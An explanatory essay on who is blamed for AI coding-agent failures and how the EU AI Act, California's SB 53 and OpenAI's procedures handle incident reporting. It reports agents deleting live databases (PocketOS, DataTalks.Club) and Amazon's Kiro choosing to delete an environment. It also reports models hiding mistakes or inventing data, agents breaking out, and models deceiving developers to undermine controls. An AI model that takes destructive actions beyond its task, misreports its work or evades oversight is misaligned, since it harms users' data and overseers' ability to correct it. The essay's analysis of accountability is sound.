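After the crash, Lion Air told its pilots to describe defects in detail, brief the engineer on duty fully, and treat disagreements between airspeed or altitude readings as serious occurrences. These instructions could help a pilot who didn't know which facts mattered, but a pilot who still hadn't heard of MCAS would have had to describe its effects without knowing their common cause.

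## AI agents in companies: who is held at fault and who must report

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a company's computers, often taking many steps without asking anyone. The developer in charge of one has a job similar to an airline pilot's, except that an agent can delete a database in seconds, before anyone can step in. Several such failures became public in 2026, and the people involved explained them in very different ways. Their explanations are some evidence on whether AI errors lead people to blame themselves, but they can't show whether self-blame keeps people silent, because the public hears only from those who spoke up.

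### Three failures and who took the blame

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it had been working on a routine task in a test environment, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports that the deletion caused a 30-hour outage and that PocketOS recovered its data two days later.

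The founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent to explain itself. It listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote, "you never asked me to delete anything". In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted as lifeof_jer, Crane described "systemic failures" at two suppliers, Cursor and the database host Railway, and did not blame himself. He also criticised the whole industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it was making those connections safe.

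The agent's "confession" is weak evidence about why it deleted anything, since a language model can write a fluent apology for almost any mistake when asked. But the confession may have made it easier for Crane to blame the AI, whereas the insurance clerk has no written admission from the software that dropped a decimal point.

Earlier that year, another agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, had deleted a live database belonging to Alexey Grigorev, who blamed himself. Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free online courses in data engineering. He was using the agent with Terraform, a program that sets up and removes cloud servers, and had left the file listing his existing servers on an old computer. After he supplied the file, the agent used Terraform to remove everything on the list, including two and a half years of students' coursework. Amazon's support staff restored the data about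 a day later.

Grigorev published a detailed account in which he wrote that he had relied too heavily on the agent. He had also rejected its advice to keep two projects separate. He resolved to review the agent's plans himself and to run any destructive commands by hand. This is behavioural self-blame. His resolution alone would have protected only his own database, but by publishing his account to thousands of strangers, he also warned other people who let agents run Terraform.

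In the third failure, part of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, stopped working for 13 hours in December 2025. Amazon and some of its employees disagree about the cause. The Financial Times report *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cites four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers had let Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

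Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or without one. The interruption affected only a service that customers use to track their spending, in one region. Amazon said no customers had contacted it about the interruption, and it called the newspaper's claim of a second outage "entirely false".

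Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, normally needs two people to approve its changes, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026). When it made the mistake, it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected because of a human error. An Amazon spokesperson quoted in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* said that "Kiro puts developers in control" because users choose which actions it can take.

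Both explanations of the outage can be true. The permissions explain why Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it chose deletion as the best course of action. Like the misread invoice, the outage involved two failures, and Amazon's label covers only one. Amazon sells Kiro, so it had a commercial reason to prefer that label. Its employees may have had reasons to prefer the other explanation, since some of them doubted the company's push to adopt AI coding tools.

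| Failure | Who explained it | What they blamed |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS database | The founder | Two suppliers and the wider industry |
| DataTalks.Club database | The founder | His own reliance on the agent |
| Amazon cloud service | The company | An employee's mistake with permissions |
| | Unnamed employees | The agent |

In response to the December outage, Amazon now requires a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems, which should catch some wrong permissions. But an engineer with the right permissions might still see Kiro propose to delete a working environment and stop it. That near miss would involve no user error, so an engineer who had learned to think of the outage as user error might not connect the two.

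Crane and Grigorev each ran the organisation that lost its data, so neither needed a manager's permission to publish. An employee usually does, and may also risk losing their job. The share of public accounts in which people blame themselves may therefore be a poor guide to how often people do so. Suppose 100 developers lose data to an agent, and 50 blame themselves while 50 blame the agent. If one developer from the first group and ten from the second publish accounts, readers will see ten times as many accounts blaming the agent, even though the groups are the same size.

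### The nearest human as a crumple zone

Amazon's reply resembles a pattern the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, the human nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, even if they had little control over the system. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

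One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, then stalled the aircraft. Many accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, but Elish argues that the automation helped create the conditions for them.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to supervise it. Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone, but also that Uber supervised its safety drivers poorly and had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

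Elish's idea concerns blame from other people. An overseer may fear that blame without accepting it, as many hospital staff seem to. The loan-decision experiments suggest that people also assign themselves a larger share of the blame when their partner is an AI, so they may be partly prepared to agree when others blame them.

People can also use the idea to excuse too much. Grigorev had real control over his agent, and nobody pushed the blame onto him. Whether an operator has become a crumple zone depends on what they could see and change at the time. The engineer whose permissions Kiro used may have had plenty of control over those permissions but very little over what Kiro did with them.

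In an IBM survey of 8,800 employees and 1,500 heads of human resources, 43% of the employees said that they take the blame when AI goes wrong (Canadian HR Reporter, *‘It was the AI, not me’*, 2026). They may have meant that their managers blame them, that they blame themselves, or both, so the figure is not an estimate of self-blame.

In the same survey, 41% of heads of human resources believed that many employees may not feel safe challenging or overriding an AI's output. Where the head of human resources shared responsibility for choosing which decisions stay with people, 76% of employees felt safe challenging or overriding AI output, compared with 43% where human resources only gave advice. Companies that share this responsibility with human resources may also be better run in other ways, so the arrangement itself might not explain the gap.

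Vanessa Lapointe, a Canadian employment lawyer interviewed for the article, thinks employers should treat AI like any other work tool. She considers discipline appropriate when an employee pastes information an AI made up into a client message without reviewing it and this damages the company. She views the case differently if the employee followed the policy, checked the information and still missed the mistake.

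This seems fair, but it could discourage the most useful reports. Suppose the insurance clerk has 400 invoices to approve in an eight-hour day, or 72 seconds for each. If the clerk reports approving the £12,500 without opening the invoice, they admit to the kind of conduct that Lapointe says deserves discipline. They may not think to add that nobody could have checked all 400 invoices in a day. A colleague who checked carefully and still missed an error has less to fear from reporting it, but the employer wouldn't learn from that report that the queue is too long.

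### OpenAI's procedure for flagging misbehaving models

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would publicly report its own models' misbehaviour, along with reports of six cases. Misalignment means, roughly, that a model's behaviour departs from what its developers or users intended. In some of the cases, models had hidden their mistakes or invented data, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

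Any employee may flag a suspected case. OpenAI's safety and alignment teams then review it and place it on one of three tracks:

| Track | When OpenAI will report the case publicly |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Later, generally because the case is complex and involves other organisations |

OpenAI may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating, though legal and security obligations can delay the details. If reviewers decide against disclosing an incident, an employee who disagrees can take the matter to senior leadership. OpenAI says it favours disclosure even when it isn't sure how significant an incident is.

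Parts of this would help employees who doubt themselves, because they need only suspect a problem to report it, and specialists then decide what it was. An engineer who isn't sure whether a model misbehaved or the instructions were bad can report the problem without knowing which it was.

But the engineer first has to consider that the model may be at fault. Suppose an engineer asks a model to complete a table of sales figures and later finds a figure that is in none of the source files. The engineer might conclude that the model made it up, or that they attached the wrong version of a file. If they think they attached the wrong file, there seems to be no misalignment to flag, and they may just attach the right one and try again. The deadlines don't help here, because they only limit how long OpenAI takes to publish a case after someone has raised it.

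The right of appeal also suits confident people better. Employees can go to senior leadership if they still believe OpenAI should disclose an incident after the reviewers have disagreed. Someone who thinks the incident was probably their own fault is unlikely to do that.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) prohibits retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, which requires only a reasonable belief that there may be a problem. Staff can report anonymously, and managers must listen and pass concerns on. OpenAI says that its review of an AI safety concern is not a formal investigation, so employees who raise one need not feel they are starting a case against anyone, including themselves.

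OpenAI's policy protects people who speak up from retaliation, but it does not guarantee leniency for mistakes they reveal. Its definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management". An employee who reports that they approved a model's harmful command could therefore receive a poor performance review for it, and OpenAI could say that the review was unrelated to the report. The FAA's waiver for pilots addresses this problem by removing the penalty for certain accidental violations.

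OpenAI's definition of misconduct may also affect what staff are willing to admit. The policy lists breaches of the company's AI policies as misconduct only when they are intentional, which should reassure someone who overlooked an error. Its examples of security misconduct, however, include improper access to systems and mishandling restricted data, and don't mention intent. An engineer who accidentally gave an agent too much access might therefore hesitate to report what it did. Anonymity would help less than usual, because the details of the incident could identify the only person who was running that agent.

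AIWI, which advises people in AI companies who are considering raising concerns, warns that internal reporting can carry serious personal risk. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. This does not show that reporting internally is riskier than going to a regulator. If 95% of whistleblowers first reported internally, for example, they would make up more than 90% of retaliation cases even if both routes were equally risky.

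Automated review could make reporting depend less on what staff think of their own performance. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's automated review of its internal coding agents caught everything employees had reported, and more. But the comparison covers only the problems they reported. If employees noticed 100 problems and reported 20, a system that caught all 20 might have caught many or few of the other 80.

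Somebody also has to act on what people and monitors find. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes a technical report in which OpenAI acknowledged that its staff saw early signs of trouble in 2026 but the company did not respond sooner. As with the Horizon helpdesk, persuading more people to speak up would not have solved that problem.

### The European duty to report a serious incident

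OpenAI adopted its procedure voluntarily. The European Union's AI Act will make some reports compulsory, mainly for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or prioritize emergency calls. The Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it at work. Overseers usually work for the deployer.

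Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the national authorities. An incident is serious if an AI system's failure leads, directly or indirectly, to one of several kinds of harm:

- someone's death, or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

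The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It doesn't have to prove that the system was the main cause. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, shortened to 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that needs more time can send an incomplete report first.

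Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, and if it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider first and then the authorities and any importer or distributor. If it can't reach the provider, it takes on the provider's reporting duty under Article 73.

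An invented case shows how self-blame could interrupt this sequence. An AI system in an ambulance control room suggests a priority for each emergency call, and a dispatcher confirms or changes it. A caller complains of indigestion and an aching jaw, which can be signs of a heart attack. The system suggests low priority, and the dispatcher, with six calls waiting, confirms it. The ambulance takes 50 minutes to arrive, and the caller dies.

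| | The dispatcher blames only themselves | The dispatcher describes both failures |
|---|---|---|
| The incident form | "I gave the call the wrong priority. My mistake." | "The system suggested low priority and I confirmed it." |
| The control room | Retrains the dispatcher | Tells the provider and the authorities |
| The provider | Hears nothing | Checks how the system handles similar calls |
| Article 73 | Nobody looks for a causal link | The provider has to consider whether a link is reasonably likely |

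Both forms are true, and the dispatcher's mistake doesn't remove the legal duty. The Act covers harm that an AI system causes indirectly, which can include harm from a person following its advice. In draft guidance from 2025, the European Commission gave the example of a doctor who makes a wrong decision after an AI system misreads a medical image. But a provider can't establish a link between its system and an incident it never hears about. The control room knows that someone has died but may not realise that it has identified a serious incident involving AI, because the only explanation on file is human error.

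The low standard of proof helps only after somebody has mentioned the system. Once the form records that the AI suggested low priority, it is easy to argue for a reasonable likelihood. An employer could get a good deal of protection from a form with separate questions about what the system suggested and what the person did. The dispatcher could then report the AI's suggestion truthfully and still write "my mistake" at the bottom.

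As a partial safeguard, the Act also requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. A log can show that the system suggested low priority, regardless of what the dispatcher thinks or writes, but only if someone reads it. After a death, an investigator or the family's lawyer may well ask for it.

Probably nobody will report a near miss. If the dispatcher had noticed the symptoms and sent an ambulance at once, nobody would have come to harm and Article 73 would not apply. The control room would still have to monitor the system and pass relevant information to the provider, but it would have nothing to pass on if the dispatcher saw the correction as just part of the job rather than as information about the software.

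These duties do not yet apply to the control room. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment that took effect that month postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and emergency calls, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The amendment postponed Article 26 directly. Article 73 also applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice it is postponed to the same dates.

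Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty, under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. This duty could apply to a company like OpenAI, but an incident has to involve serious harm, so a model hiding a mistake from one engineer would probably not qualify.

### California's narrower law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of the largest AI models, those that take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. It does not require the companies that use those models to report.

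| | EU AI Act, Articles 26 and 73 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Developers of the largest models |
| What they must report | Serious harm with a likely link to the AI system | A "critical safety incident" |
| Usual deadline for the developer | 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of it | 15 days after discovering it |
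| Who receives the report | National authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| When it applies | December 2027 or August 2028 | Since January 2026 |

Under SB 53, a developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority about a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law counts four situations as critical safety incidents, including death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model, death or injury after the developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.

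The fourth requires no injury. It arises when a model deceives its developer to undermine the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Self-blame could matter most here because, without an injury, the first sign may be a mismatch an engineer notices between the model's account of its work and the records. If the engineer decides that they must have misread the records, the company has not discovered the incident and the 15-day reporting period does not begin.

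SB 53 also protects employees from retaliation if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The largest developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers inside the company and must update them each month on the company's response. OpenAI's policy tells staff that they can also contact the California Attorney General's hotline without informing the company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on critical safety incidents and how to report them externally.

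Most of what goes wrong with AI agents falls below California's reporting threshold. After an incident involving OpenAI's agents became public in September 2026, Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that US transparency laws "wouldn't actually cover these events". He wants lawmakers to extend the laws because voluntary disclosure "has its limits".

SB 53 would not have required a report of the deletions at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club either, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far from catastrophic. The insurance clerk's £12,500 payment would fall outside both laws, because software that reads invoices is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses and one overpayment is not serious harm. The software's supplier will learn about the missing decimal point only if someone at the insurance company chooses to report it.
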